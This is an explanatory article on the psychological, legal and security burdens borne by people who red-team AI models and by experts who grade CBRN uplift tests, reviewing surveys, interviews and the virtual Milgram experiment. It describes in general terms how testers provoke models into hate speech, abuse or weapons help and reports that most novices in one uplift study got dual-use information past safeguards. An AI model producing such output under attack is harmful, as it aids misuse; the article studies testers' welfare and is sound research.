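# Harms to red-teamers and evaluators from exposure to harmful AI outputs

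## Who tests AI models for harmful outputs and what the work involves

Red-teaming means testing an AI model by acting as an adversary and trying to make it produce harmful output. The term comes from US military exercises in which part of a force played the enemy. Computer security adopted it, and AI developers borrowed it from that field. Developers red-team their models before release, and often afterwards, to learn whether a user could obtain hate speech, sexual content, encouragement to self-harm or help with a weapon. Someone has to try to get this material from the model, then read and grade what it produces.

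Two groups do this work. Red-teamers provoke a model into producing abusive, violent or sexual content. Domain experts in biology, chemistry, or nuclear and radiological matters design and grade tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The main burden on red-teamers is psychological, because long hours of drawing out and reading cruel content can have lasting effects. Domain experts mainly face legal and security burdens, since they have to guard their notes from weapons tests, which may fall under export-control, secrecy or terrorism law. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists both problems among the risks of the practice: psychological harm to people who must think like adversaries, and "information hazards", which are findings that would enable misuse if they got out. Its remedy for information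 hazards is strict control of access, which testers then have to work under.

Red-teamers who test whether an image model will generate child sexual abuse material handle output that may be illegal to possess. Domain experts who grade a model's plans for mass killings spend days reading about how to kill people.

### The red-teamer's job

Testers often start by studying the people who might misuse a model. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) explains that a tester may have to learn how members of a harmful group behave before trying to draw hate speech from a model. In *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), one worker describes reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language, then working through the material with the team. Such groups use coded language, and a tester who does not know it will miss it in a model's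 answer.

The tester then adopts a persona, such as a harasser, a trafficker or a terrorist, for the length of a session and works out what such a person would ask for. Some personas are not malicious. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's testers play scammers, but also how they held long conversations with a chatbot as someone in mourning or someone intending self-harm, to see how it would reply.

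Testers converse with the model, reading each answer and adjusting their next message. Some testers instead work from a prepared list of prompts. One tester in the study by Zhang and colleagues found this reassuring because someone else had written the prompts.

The tester also has to judge the model's replies. Software can do some of this. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that a language model can reliably tell whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. They leave harder questions to people, such as how readers in different circumstances would react to a reply or whether it makes the tester uncomfortable, so the tester's own discomfort is part of the assessment.

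After a test, OpenAI asks its outside testers to record the exchange, the category of harm, a risk level on a set scale and their reasons for choosing that level. The company also uses testers' prompts as seeds for automated evaluations, so the harmful text stays in use after the session ends.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the job as a loop in which the tester simulates a malicious user, anticipates the harm, documents it and starts again. Testers' freedom within this loop varies a good deal. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who do this work or work close to it. One safety researcher began the day by reading up on new models and threats, then met colleagues to design test plans, set up the testing environment, simulated attacks, analysed the results and wrote a report with suggested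 fixes for other departments. A tester at a large social media platform had far less freedom, working in a team of four that divided a list of keywords among its members and kept its discussions within that list.

### The domain expert's job

Domain experts spend much of their time on uplift tests, which measure how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a dangerous task, compared with working without the model. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. The test therefore needs a comparison group, realistic tasks, and graders who can tell whether an answer would work.

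*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the job. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights ran the study on a model that was not yet public. Weapons specialists on the team first helped decide who counted as a non-expert, which stages of an attack a plan had to cover, and how large a difference between groups would matter. The team also wrote a scenario for each type of weapon, with a profile of about a page describing an imagined attacker's life history, radicalisation and motives.

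Then 527 non-experts wrote attack plans in the first person, as that attacker. Some could use the model, while others had only an ordinary search engine. Sessions on the first day lasted six hours. Facilitators, each responsible for roughly five to fifteen participants, checked that every plan was complete and removed any remark that would reveal that the writer had used a model.

Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The technical graders included scientists with a doctorate or close to one, weapons specialists and people with decades of experience with nuclear reactors. They scored each stage of a plan for accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and estimated its chance of success. The operational graders, who were terrorism researchers and people with long careers in the military, intelligence or police, estimated whether security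 forces would stop the plot. Two graders of each kind read every plan, and an extra one read it if their scores were far apart. Because one group of participants wrote on both days, the study produced around 700 plans, and each expert read about forty on average. Graders had instructions to account for missing steps and errors in the score without supplying the steps or explaining the errors, which meant they did not write down corrections to attack plans.

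The findings informed the release decision. The graders' scores showed material uplift only in the radiological domain. The developer added training data to address the problem, updated its content filter and repeated the test before wider deployment.

Other uplift tests take place in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The novices attempted five tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half of the novices could use AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Staff gave safety training but no technical help, so the experts' work was to design the study and assess the results. The team defined success for each task and measured the samples without knowing which group had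 made them. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, which is not a significant difference. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security contributed to the design, weighed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication.

Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with the internet alone. Nearly 90% of participants had little difficulty obtaining dual-use information (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications) despite the models' safeguards. The experts who run such a test may therefore also be held responsible for what several dozen strangers learned in it.

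Experts also assess models outside controlled trials. Microsoft's red team has called in specialists several times to assess output that neither its own members nor a language model could evaluate, and OpenAI had scientists examine what its o1 models could contribute to biological experiments.

### Who does the testing

Some testers are permanent staff. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and the team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Other organizations assign the work to employees in legal, compliance or trust-and-safety departments. Gillespie and colleagues observe that these employees usually have secure jobs but may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request.

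Developers are reportedly moving the work to outside vendors, often overseas. *Organization Matters* gives some idea of who does this work in China. Most of its interviewees worked inside technology companies or did research at universities, two worked for outsourcing firms, and two had joined government projects as interns or outside experts. More than half had less than a year's experience. One tester at an outsourcing firm said the company recruits unusually aggressive users to work as attackers alongside its professionals.

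Some testers are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. For an early project, Anthropic recruited several hundred of them to provoke its chatbot and judge the replies, and gave them no training. Volunteers also test models. More than 2,000 people tried to make leading models misbehave at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention, where the organisers had lowered the technical barriers enough for children to join. Other members of the public report flaws through bug bounties, which pay for such reports.

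Companies usually bring in outside specialists to test a single model. OpenAI consulted more than 50 for GPT-4 in 2023. Governments also work in this field, through bodies such as the AI safety institutes of Britain and Japan, so a specialist's report may go to a ministry rather than a company.

These categories overlap. Of the nine red-teamers who answered the survey by Zhang and colleagues, four also labelled data and worked as content moderators, who review material posted or flagged online and decide whether it may stay. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relies on 22 interviews, partly because the work is hard to observe directly. Companies test in private, and academic teams usually keep their projects confidential until they publish.

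### Why exposure comes with the job

A red-teaming session counts as a success once the model has written something it should not have, so when the model refuses, the tester tries another approach. A red-teamer who never gets a harmful answer has, for practical purposes, found nothing. Gillespie and colleagues quote one red-teamer as saying, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

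Uplift tests differ on this point. A finding of no uplift is a valid result, as the laboratory trial shows, but the experts reach it only by having people attempt the dangerous task and then assessing every attempt. They are therefore exposed to the material whatever the result.

Testers also see outputs that ordinary users would not. Developers sometimes give them early versions of a model without its safeguards to learn what it can do. The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Better safeguards do not necessarily reduce the burden on testers. Ahmad and colleagues expect more robust models to take more effort to break, and more capable ones to require more knowledge from whoever judges the output. Even where automated tools write the prompts, a person still has to read the answers that a machine cannot grade.

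### Names for the psychological harm

A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires exposure to a traumatic event, followed by symptoms such as intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness. In DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, a traumatic event involves actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The patient may have lived through it, witnessed it, learned that it happened to someone close, or had repeated or extreme exposure to its details. Exposure through electronic media, films or pictures counts only if it is repeated or extreme and is part of the person's work. Content moderators have relied on this rule in lawsuits against their employers.

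How the rule applies to red-teamers is less clear. A paid tester who reads about abuse all day meets the condition about work, while a volunteer at a weekend event may not. Much of what a model writes also describes events that never happened. DSM-5 requires a traumatic event, and an invented one may not qualify, so a tester could have all the symptoms and still not meet the criteria for the diagnosis.

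Secondary traumatic stress means trauma-like symptoms from exposure to other people's trauma. Therapists and emergency workers can develop it, and researchers have documented it in content moderators. It is not a separate diagnosis in DSM-5. For red-teamers, the most likely source is the research stage, because the blogs, abusers and victims they encounter there are real.

Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. Pendse and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist Brett Litz. It is not a DSM-5 diagnosis, and it requires no threat to anyone's life, only an act that the person believes to be wrong. A content moderator may suffer it from looking at what others have posted, while a red-teamer has also written the request for the harmful output.

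## Why producing disturbing content may affect testers differently from viewing it

Pendse and colleagues call red-teaming "interactional labour" because the tester plays a malicious user and creates the harmful content together with the model, whereas a content moderator mostly observes what other people have posted. In their view, this active role brings mental health risks that observing does not. Gillespie and colleagues had drawn much the same distinction a few months earlier, and noted that there was little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

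Because there is so little research, both teams reason from other occupations. Testers repeatedly see disturbing material. They take on a malicious persona to elicit it, write part of it themselves, imagine its victims and record it in detail. Actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators each do something similar, and some of them are harmed by it. These comparisons apply to red-teamers only to the extent that red-teaming also involves whatever harms those workers, and nobody has checked this for several steps of the testers' work.

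### Repeated exposure

The comparison with moderators is closest here, because both groups deal with graphic violence, hate speech, sexual abuse and self-harm. The proposed mechanism is that distress builds up with each exposure. Pendse and colleagues cite Ruth Spence and others' survey of 188 moderators, in which those who saw distressing content more often also reported more distress. Gillespie and colleagues add emergency responders, journalists and police investigators to the comparison, since they also encounter traumatic material repeatedly at work.

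Moderators may screen thousands of images or videos a day, many of them showing real events. But a red-teamer in a long conversation with a model gets through fewer items, and the model has invented much of what they contain. Moderators told researchers that video affected them far more with the sound on, so some muted it or shrank the picture. Pendse and colleagues point out that red-teamers who test voice models may not be able to mute the sound.

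This step does not depend on the tester's active role. If exposure were the only problem, red-teaming would be another form of moderation. The case for treating it separately depends on the arguments that follow.

### Playing the attacker

Pendse and colleagues draw on acting to consider the effects of taking on a persona. They suggest that the boundary between self and role can blur, so that a performer carries the character's thoughts or feelings into ordinary life. Performance researcher Mark Seton called this "post-dramatic stress". His conference paper *‘Post-Dramatic’ Stress* described actors who seem to "live out" their latest roles and prolong destructive habits after the production ends. Seton says he chose the term, which is not a diagnosis, "evocatively and provocatively". He relied on his observation of actor training and a review of limited research.

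Pendse and colleagues also cite his later work on actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer for medical trainees and then began to notice similar symptoms in themselves. Their more extreme examples include performers who had nightmares about their characters' traumas or re-enacted parts of a role during psychosis. These cases show that such effects happen, but not how often.

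Surveys give a slightly better idea of how often demanding roles affect actors. Around 40% of actors in the Australian Actors' Wellbeing Study had difficulty relaxing or "letting go" after an emotionally and physically demanding role, according to the University of Sydney (2015). The performers' union promoted the survey through its bulletin and at cast meetings, and 782 members replied (MEAA, 2015). Actors who were already struggling may have been more likely to answer. Many respondents also had low incomes, which they identified as a source of stress, and difficulty winding down is much less serious than illness. In separate research, summarised in the University of Adelaide's *Actors highly vulnerable to mental health problems*, some actors had nightmares and intrusive thoughts related to their roles.

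Psychologists have studied acting much less than other art forms, as *Rating the Acting Moment* points out, even though many people believe Method acting, in which the actor tries to feel what the character feels, is dangerous. Actors can also carry pleasant effects over from a role, according to the research review in *Oxytocin predicts positive affect gains in a role-play interaction*. Performance psychologists generally regard strain at the boundary between actor and role as expected and reversible, according to *Persona-mediated dissociation*. On that view, a red-teamer who still feels tainted by a persona after work is having a normal reaction that should pass.

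People who play patients for medical training may be a better comparison than stage actors, since they, like red-teamers, take on a distressing role for a practical purpose. *Simulation Training in Psychiatry for Medical Education* reports that some find the role blurs into their own lives, and that the effect varies with temperament, age and personal history. In contrast, *Developing Simulated and Virtual Patients in Psychological Assessment* noted no negative consequences across 294 simulations. It used clinical psychologists and psychotherapists rather than professional actors because of the difficulty of leaving such roles. It credited the clinicians' training, their contact with colleagues and their freedom to withdraw at any time for the lack of harm. Without a comparison group, it is unclear which of these helped or whether actors would have fared worse.

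Gillespie and colleagues also compare red-teamers to undercover police. Both break rules for a good cause, and officers who do so regularly sometimes experience a "loss of self". But an undercover officer may live among criminals for months, whereas a tester types at a desk and can close the chat window.

Pendse and colleagues mention content moderators who came to adopt the fringe views they were reviewing. Those moderators had not role-played, so a red-teamer who starts to think like an extremist may have picked up that thinking from reading extremist material rather than from playing an extremist.

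The claim that personas harm testers therefore rests mainly on analogy. Testers' own discomfort is part of the assessment, so they have to monitor their reactions all the time, which might make the work even harder than acting. Actors who keep monitoring their own reactions during a performance find it tiring and destabilising, according to *Persona-mediated dissociation*. Nobody has tested whether it adds to testers' strain.

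### Writing part of the harm

Unlike an actor, who speaks lines that someone else wrote, a red-teamer usually writes the attacker's lines. Gillespie and colleagues say that doing this well takes an "antagonistic imagination". They expect that testers who cannot separate these transgressions from their own identity may feel guilt and think less of themselves.

Moral injury, described earlier, is one psychological theory that explains how this could happen. Another comes from the psychologist Tory Higgins, who proposed in 1987 that people feel distress when they see a gap between who they are and who they want or ought to be. Testers who discover they are good at inventing abuse may feel such a gap. In both theories the damage comes from how people judge themselves, so it could occur even if the act hurt nobody.

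The evidence that taking part is worse than watching comes from studies of people who have killed. Pendse and colleagues cite several studies of US veterans, most of them by Shira Maguen and others. Veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of PTSD than those who had not, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences and for how much violence each veteran had seen. The second adjustment matters because it separates the effect of killing from that of witnessing violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have symptoms of PTSD, intrusive thoughts, and higher rates of depression and anxiety, but they are surrounded by killing all day, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from doing it themselves.

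Some direct evidence supports this step too. Red-teamers in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported guilt and moral injury, and those who were better at the job tended to feel worse about themselves.

Writing the request might also protect testers by preparing them for the output. Cait McMahon, who has written on self-care for journalists, advises them to find out what traumatic material will be like before they look at it. A red-teamer who has just asked for a description of torture has at least some warning, while a moderator may open the next video with none. Neither Pendse and colleagues nor Gillespie and colleagues weigh this possible benefit against the guilt.

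### The virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment

Red-teamers know they are typing to a machine, but Pendse and colleagues argue that simulated harm can still cause distress. They rely on a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment.

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The volunteers did not know that the shocks were fake and that the stranger was working with Milgram. In one version with 40 volunteers, 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts, and almost all showed signs of distress. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) removed the deception to find out whether people would react as if the situation were real even when they knew for certain that it was not.

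The participants were staff and students at University College London. Each sat in a small room with images projected on three walls and the floor, wearing glasses that gave the scene depth. They faced the Learner across a desk, a computer-generated woman of about 30 who was not realistic enough to be mistaken for a person. The participant read out a cue word and four possible answers. When the Learner chose wrongly or did not reply, the participant turned up the voltage on a shock machine and pressed a button, which set off a buzz. This happened on 20 of 32 questions.

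Twenty-three participants could see and hear the Learner throughout. She grew uncomfortable, protested that she had never agreed to this and demanded to stop. At the next-to-last shock her head slumped forward, and she stopped responding. For the other 11, a partition hid the Learner after a few seconds of introductions. From then on her answers appeared only as text, and she never protested.

Each session consisted of five minutes of rest, about ten minutes of questions, another five minutes of rest, and an interview. The researchers recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating and indicates arousal. They also gave participants a 24-item questionnaire on bodily signs such as trembling, counted the shocks, and timed how long people hesitated when the Learner did not answer.

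| Measure | Learner seen and heard (23 people) | Learner answering by text (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Had wanted to stop early | 12 | 1 |
| Median score for bodily signs, before and during | 7.6 and 14.8 | 12.1 and 17.4 |
| Mean heart rate at rest, early and late in the questions | 70.2, 74.4 and 78.0 | 77.7, 82.0 and 78.7 |
| Median wait before the shock at the first of two final silences | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

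Skin conductance was also higher in the group that could see the Learner, and the difference appeared during the later shocks, when she was protesting. Eight participants repeated the question after she fell silent, and two later admitted that they had stressed the correct answers to help her. Some said they could continue only because they kept reminding themselves that nothing was really happening. Slater and colleagues explain this by distinguishing participants' explicit knowledge that no one is in pain from their implicit sense, built up from everything they see and hear, that someone is.

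Red-teamers mostly work with text, so the smaller, text-only group is more relevant to them, but its results are much weaker. Skin conductance responses became more frequent once the questions began, and heart rate rose at first. Pendse and colleagues take such changes as evidence of stress even with a text-only victim. But heart rate fell back towards its resting level by the end, and the rise in self-reported bodily signs was not statistically significant. With only 11 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The changes it did find may also have had causes unrelated to the Learner, since participants were performing an unfamiliar task beside an experimenter and heard a loud buzz with every shock.

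The text condition also left out what red-teamers find disturbing. The hidden Learner sent single words from a memory test, while a model may write pages of abuse or describe someone begging for help. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what would have happened if she had protested in writing. An experiment with written protests would be much closer to red-teaming.

The victim's position also differs. In the laboratory, the participant was hurting the Learner, the character on the screen. A red-teamer who asks a chatbot for messages to torment a schoolgirl is treating the chatbot as an accomplice and only imagines the girl. The experiment is closer to testing in which the red-teamer abuses a model that is playing a frightened person.

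### Imagining victims, documenting harm and starting again

Testers have to think about who would suffer if an attack worked. Pendse and colleagues compare this with therapy, where practitioners may develop compassion fatigue, a loss of compassion caused by their work. They cite Holly Bell and others, who found that social workers can develop it when they feel they have little effect or spend their time on repetitive tasks. Red-teamers may feel the same, because there is always another possible harm to test for. Gillespie and colleagues note that nobody knows how many of the problems found by red-teamers have been fixed by developers.

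The link between therapists' experience and testers' rests only on analogy. Therapists listen to real clients who have suffered, while testers imagine people who might be harmed. Therapists can also see clients recover, and writers on trauma therapy describe practitioners who become more empathetic and gain respect for people's resilience. Red-teamers rarely have contact with the people they protect.

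After a model produces something harmful, the tester has to write up what it was and how it came about. Pendse and colleagues liken this to the work of conflict photographers, who record suffering they have witnessed. The proposed explanation is that recording the material forces a person to go back over it closely. Gavin Rees, who writes guidance for journalists, says traumatic images are like radiation in that the harm depends on the dose. McMahon lists possible warning signs in photojournalists, such as heavier drinking, missed deadlines, nausea and doubts about the purpose of journalism.

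Such guidance draws on experience but does not isolate the effect of documentation. Conflict photographers have often been in danger and seen people die, either of which could explain their symptoms. The comparison suggests measuring whether red-teamers who write long reports fare worse than those who only tick a category.

After filing a report, the tester starts again. Content moderators' work is similarly monotonous and gives them little feedback. Sarah Roberts, who interviewed moderators for a book, found that they felt best about the job when they knew they had helped someone, for instance by prompting a rescue, but they seldom heard how such cases turned out. Pendse and colleagues expect repetition to get worse for red-teamers if software takes over the familiar attacks, because people may then spend more of their time on the strange and extreme material that software cannot yet produce.

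### Selinger and Leong's account

The best-known first-person description of red-teaming comes from Evan Selinger, who teaches philosophy at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and Brenda Leong, who works on AI governance as a partner at the law firm Luminos.Law. Both are red team members, according to WBUR (2024), which interviewed them after they published "Getting AI ready for the real world takes a terrible human toll" in the *Boston Globe* on 11 January 2024.

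They expected to remember for far too long "that dead face swinging from the hand fisted in its hair". They wrote that the work takes "a deep emotional toll" and will never be finished as long as generative AI exists. In the same article, they remarked that a more sinister imagination makes for better work.

Selinger and Leong's account fits several parts of the argument, so it is hard to use as evidence for any one of them. The dead face is a memory of a model's output, and a moderator could have the same memory after seeing a similar picture. The remark about sinister imagination is closer to what Pendse and colleagues mean by interactional labour, since it concerns what testers have to invent for the job. Selinger and Leong wrote an opinion article to draw attention to a problem, so their experience shows that the work can be distressing but not how common that distress is.

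### Abuse aimed at the tester's own group

Red-teaming benefits from testers who have themselves been targets of a form of abuse. Pendse and colleagues quote a participant at the 2023 DEF CON event who advised others to use "your own experience to attack the system". The AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury has argued that companies need people from varied backgrounds to test how models deal with race, gender, sexuality, politics and class.

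Gillespie and colleagues worry that a company with few minority employees may rely on them unfairly, and that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative, especially when they are volunteers. The psychological burden may also be greater. A gay tester who tries to make a model produce homophobic abuse has to think like the abuser and then read an attack on their own group, in words they may have heard from real people.

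No study has yet compared testers who elicit abuse aimed at their own group with colleagues who elicit abuse aimed at other groups. Some testers in the first group may prefer to do this work themselves because they know what others would overlook. The work could still plausibly harm them more, and the usual reassurance that the victim is imaginary does not help much, since they belong to the group the abuse targets.

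### Objections and replies

The virtual Milgram experiment measured arousal over about ten minutes, not illness over months. It therefore does not support the word "extended" in Pendse and colleagues' statement that harming virtual characters can create "extended states of distress". Slater and colleagues designed the experiment so that any distress would be temporary. At the end, the Learner reappeared and told participants that she was fine. The researchers checked participants for ill effects before they left, but reported no later follow-up. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* mentions a critic who thought the experiment could traumatise participants, but this was an ethical objection rather than a finding.

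Red-teamers may go through something similar every working day, and small amounts of stress may add up. However, moderators often become emotionally desensitised over time, which Pendse and colleagues describe as a natural adaptation. Red-teamers' reports of nightmares and intrusive thoughts are better evidence of lasting effects, although they don't establish whether producing the content or being exposed to it caused these symptoms.

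A second difficulty with the comparison is that soldiers and slaughterhouse workers killed, whereas nobody dies when a chatbot writes a threat. Pendse and colleagues accept this difference. Their best reply is that moral injury depends on how people judge their own actions, and people can be ashamed of things that hurt no one. This makes harm to red-teamers possible, but it gives no reason to expect symptoms as severe or as common as those of veterans who killed.

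Like testers, Slater's participants knew that the exchange was artificial. They were distressed anyway, but mainly when they could see and hear someone suffer. The result therefore applies more readily to testers of video, voice or lifelike characters than to those who read text. Text testers have another reason for unease, because the extremist blogs they study are real and actual users may be able to get the same answers from the model.

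Red-teamers also do this work to prevent harm, which might protect them from guilt. A later experiment gives some support to this idea. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) put 40 male students through a similar procedure. Beforehand, some listed good things about science and what they had in common with scientists, while the rest answered the same questions about being a student. Self-reported stress rose by an average of 15.8 points in the science group and 28.7 in the other, though the scores varied so widely that the difference is uncertain. The science group did not seem to care less about the Learner, since they hesitated longer before the last shocks and probably emphasized the correct answers more to help him.

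If the same holds for red-teaming, believing in the purpose of the work could reduce testers' distress without making them indifferent to what they write. An employee who sees developers fix the flaws can probably keep that belief more easily than a contractor who hears nothing after submitting a report.

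## What studies of red-teamers have measured

Three research teams have asked red-teamers, or people doing closely related work, how the work affected them. Anthropic surveyed some of its crowdworkers for a 2022 paper. A team largely from Microsoft Research surveyed and interviewed people in several kinds of content work in 2023, and a Korean team measured testers' distress before and after a single session for a 2026 paper.

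Anthropic's workers mostly enjoyed themselves, some of the people surveyed in 2023 described guilt, and the Korean testers became much more distressed but generally wanted to continue. Much of this apparent conflict could come from differences in who answered, what they had been doing and when the researchers asked.

### Enjoyment among Anthropic's crowdworkers

The oldest figures come from a project Anthropic ran with untrained crowdworkers before ChatGPT was released. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 workers in the United States to get harmful replies from a chatbot. The team worried that the task might harm the workers and took advice from people who had managed content moderation at large technology companies. The paper reports that the workers enjoyed the task, felt motivated by the aim of making AI less harmful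 and had no significant negative emotions. It bases this on "surveys and informal feedback" and gives no ratings from the workers.

The ratings that Ganguli and colleagues do report come from reviewers, not from people doing red-teaming. After the attacks were finished, Anthropic had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations, judge whether the attack had worked and label the type of harm. The reviewers had not written the conversations they read, so their position was closer to a content moderator's than to a red-teamer's. The researchers thought reviewing was potentially riskier than red-teaming and gave it only to freelancers they knew better and could talk to every day.

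After every ten tasks, or 100 conversations, the reviewers could fill in an optional survey rating how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The team received 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 each for "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid", and 0.16 for "hostile". Positive feelings scored higher, with 1.73 for "attentive", 1.33 for "active" and 0.92 for "inspired". Even the highest of these is below the middle of the scale, so the reviewers seem to have felt calm concentration more than the enthusiasm in the written comments, one of which called the tasks "so fun".

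Someone could be doing badly even when the averages are this low. A mean of 0.31 over 49 responses is a total of about 15 points, which could come from fifteen mildly upset responses or from four at or near the maximum with the rest at zero. The responses were also de-identified, so readers can't tell from the averages whether any high scores came from one person who was upset every time.

The way the team collected the responses may have made them more positive. Researchers sent the survey by hand through the same chat channel they used to give instructions and answer questions, and the replies came in irregularly. Reviewers who disliked the work could stop doing it or ignore the survey. The team took no measurements before the work began, and the survey's ten emotions do not cover sleep, intrusive memories or guilt that appears later.

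The attackers' exposure was also very uneven. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts, averaging more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. A survey of all the attackers would therefore mostly describe people who had done little red-teaming. Workers chose their own topics and could avoid upsetting ones. Some asked for one insult after another, changing the target and the first letter, because the platform paid them per set of conversations. This work is very different from that of a professional who has to test a model's responses on child abuse for months.

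Software now writes many of the attacks, but people still have to read the results, sometimes including the researchers who built the automated tests. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) mentions that its authors read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while checking their simulations' output. It warns that people who review automated red-teaming face exposure similar to that of people who red-team by hand. This is the researchers' own observation, and they did not measure the effects of the exposure.

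### Guilt, sleep and intrusive thoughts

In *AURA*, Zhang and colleagues looked for more lasting effects among people who do this work for a living. Between June and August 2023 they surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 about content moderation, data labelling and red-teaming. Most were moderators or labellers; only nine respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming, and four respondents and one interviewee did nothing else. A red-teamer with symptoms might therefore have developed them while moderating.

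The red-teamers spent less time with harmful content than the others. Their median was 15 hours a week, whereas 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40 hours. Their median stretch was 1.5 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for all respondents. But the content they saw was at least as severe. Eight of the nine had dealt with hate speech and eight with self-harm, compared with 78% of the whole sample for each.

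Respondents rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5 on average, between "fair" and "good". Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. Both averages cover all 67 respondents, only nine of whom (13%) were red-teamers. If those nine had rated their sleep a full point lower than everyone else, the overall average would have fallen by only about 0.13, so the survey cannot show whether red-teamers slept badly or well.

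Poorer sleep correlated with more hours of exposure per week (0.36) and with longer unbroken stretches of exposure (0.43). If red-teamers responded to hours in the same way, their shorter exposure should have protected their sleep. This assumes that an hour spent inventing abuse has the same effect as an hour spent reviewing it, which researchers would need to test. The correlations also don't show that exposure caused the poor sleep, since long working hours can disturb sleep whatever the work involves.

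Moral injury is the finding that applies most directly to red-teamers. Zhang and colleagues identified it by analysing what people had said, rather than measuring it with a questionnaire. They attributed it partly to viewing material that conflicted with workers' values and partly to red-teaming itself. Their example is the tester who studied white supremacist blogs, but that account describes immersion more than guilt. Their observation that success at red-teaming could make testers think worse of themselves fits moral injury better, but they do not say how many people felt this way.

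Some of the study's most striking accounts may come from moderators or labellers rather than red-teamers, because the researchers withheld each respondent's role to protect anonymity. Two survey respondents often went back over past choices outside work, with guilt and intrusive thoughts. Another could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts that involved violence or crimes against children. Another felt less empathy and compassion. These accounts show that content work can have lasting effects, but they are weak evidence about red-teaming.

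Not every red-teamer was struggling. One who tested models only occasionally found a walk or a game of Tetris enough after seeing a disturbing picture. The researchers found respondents through technology companies, vendors and referrals, which probably missed people who had already quit because the work was too much. But people who had been badly affected may have been more eager to take part, and there is no way to tell which of these opposing biases was stronger.

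Ren and colleagues later spoke to more people who had handled harmful AI-generated content. They mention the marginalisation of vulnerable red-teamers, but their research questions concern daily work, testing methods and company politics, so the study is more useful for understanding testers' working conditions than their health.

### Distress before and after one session

The only experiment comes from South Korea. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Koreans often look down on these universities and call them *jibangdae*, a derogatory word for regional universities. Employers may screen out their graduates, and the prejudice extends to dating and marriage. Participants tried to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express this prejudice.

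Participants joined by video call. After 20 minutes of training they filled in questionnaires, spent 45 minutes attacking the chatbot and filled in the same questionnaires again. One person asked to stop ten minutes early. Participants then had a break with a short breathing exercise, followed by an interview. The group made 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful.

The table gives the change on each of the six main scales. Cohen's d is the size of a difference, measured in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The p value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the true average change were zero.

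| Scale | Change | d | Approximate 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, rated from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 | 0.5 to 1.6 | below 0.001 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | 0.5 to 1.5 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem (regard for one's group) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.0 to 0.9 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | 0.27 | −0.2 to 0.7 | 0.241 |
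| Positive feelings | No clear change | 0.08 | −0.4 to 0.5 | 0.708 |

In the last two rows, a positive d means a fall.

The figure for distress shows how the calculation works. When the same people answer twice, the t statistic is the average change divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the changes divided by √n. Here n is the number of people. Dividing t by √n therefore gives the average change in standard deviations:

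d = t / √n = 4.81 / √20 = 4.81 / 4.47 ≈ 1.08

A common approximation for the standard error of d is √(1/n + d²/2n), which here is √(0.050 + 0.029), or about 0.28. The 95% confidence interval, d ± 1.96 standard errors, runs from about 0.5 to 1.6. The true effect could be anything from medium to very large but is unlikely to be zero.

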